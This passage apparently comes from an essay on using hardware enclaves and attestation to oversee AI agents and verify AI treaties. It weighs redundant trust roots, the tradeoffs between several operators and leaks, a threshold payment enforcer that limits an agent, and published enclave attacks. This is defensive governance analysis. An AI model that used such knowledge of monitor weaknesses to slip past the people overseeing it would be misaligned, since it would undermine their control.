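With a 4% chance of a shared failure, the company would pay for three roots and get little more protection than from one. Roots can easily share a failure. If the company ran its monitor and a web notary in separate Intel enclaves, a forged Intel report could undermine both. The two certificate chains on Azure have different owners, but Microsoft's software handles the evidence for both. A network recorder and a processor have less in common, unless the same technician installs them.

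The calculation also treats failures as accidents. An attacker chooses which roots to attack and will look for anything they share, so a buyer should examine the suppliers, software and legal jurisdictions behind each root before relying on the number of roots.

The company could be stricter and require all three roots to agree. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be only 0.0125%. But if each root also had a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day, at least one would be missing on about 14% of days, and the company would then have to stop paying suppliers or ignore its own rule. Requiring only two of the three to agree is usually a better compromise.

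Adding operators has opposite effects on integrity and confidentiality. The forum post explains that if several operators run the same work, one honest operator is enough to reveal that the results differ. But if each operator holds the same secret, one dishonest operator is enough to leak it. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest:

| Number of operators | Chance that all are dishonest | Chance that at least one is |
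|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

With ten operators, the company could be almost certain of detecting a false result, but the chance of a leak would be 40%. Secure multi-party computation can reduce this risk by splitting the data so that no single operator can read it. According to the forum post, this method adds delay and network traffic, which get worse when the operators are far apart. Spreading the operators across countries doesn't prevent leaks if each one still holds all the data, because a government has to compel only one of them.

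The company could run the small payment enforcer at three providers and keep the agent at one. The enforcers would apply fixed rules, so honest copies would always agree, whereas three copies of the agent might each word an email differently. Each enforcer would hold a share of the payment key, and any two could approve a payment. They would need to see only the supplier, the amount and the day's running total, so a dishonest provider would learn who was being paid but couldn't read the invoices. This would protect the payment limit well but leave the log of the agent's other actions with a single provider.

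### Unauditable hardware and treaties between states

Gloria Z thinks the main obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance is that nobody can audit the hardware. In her view, letting an auditor into the chip factory only moves the trust to the auditor. She thinks most other problems either have known solutions, as software bugs do, or mainly need money and effort, as reproducible builds do. She sees no settled design for two of them: trusting the vendors' keys and accounting for all of a data centre's computing power.

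The published attacks give this view partial support. Fabricked studied AMD's processors because AMD had published source code, which suggests that openness helps people find flaws. But the design of the memory encryption that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited was already public, and an open chip that encrypted its memory in the same way would be just as exposed. Chips whose keys resist physical extraction are also some way off. The forum post describes one research project on an open signing chip as a four-year programme.

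People also disagree about whether enclaves have any place in a treaty. Sceptics can point out that a cheating cloud provider wants to cut costs and has customers to lose, while a state might prepare its data centres years in advance, put pressure on chip makers and use its intelligence services. Gloria Z agrees, and adds that companies gain little from defending a commercial product against a state. She still thinks commercial demand will pay for much of the groundwork, because firms that sell private AI services also need reproducible software and attestation that outsiders can check.

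The sceptics are right about an enclave used to monitor a rival from inside the rival's own building. In Gloria Z's recomputation scheme, by contrast, the enclave mainly hides the model and the data during a rerun, and the inspector can compare the result with what the gateway recorded. If both sides chose the machine and guarded it together, neither would have the time alone with it that cheap physical attacks require, though they would still have to agree on whose chip to use.
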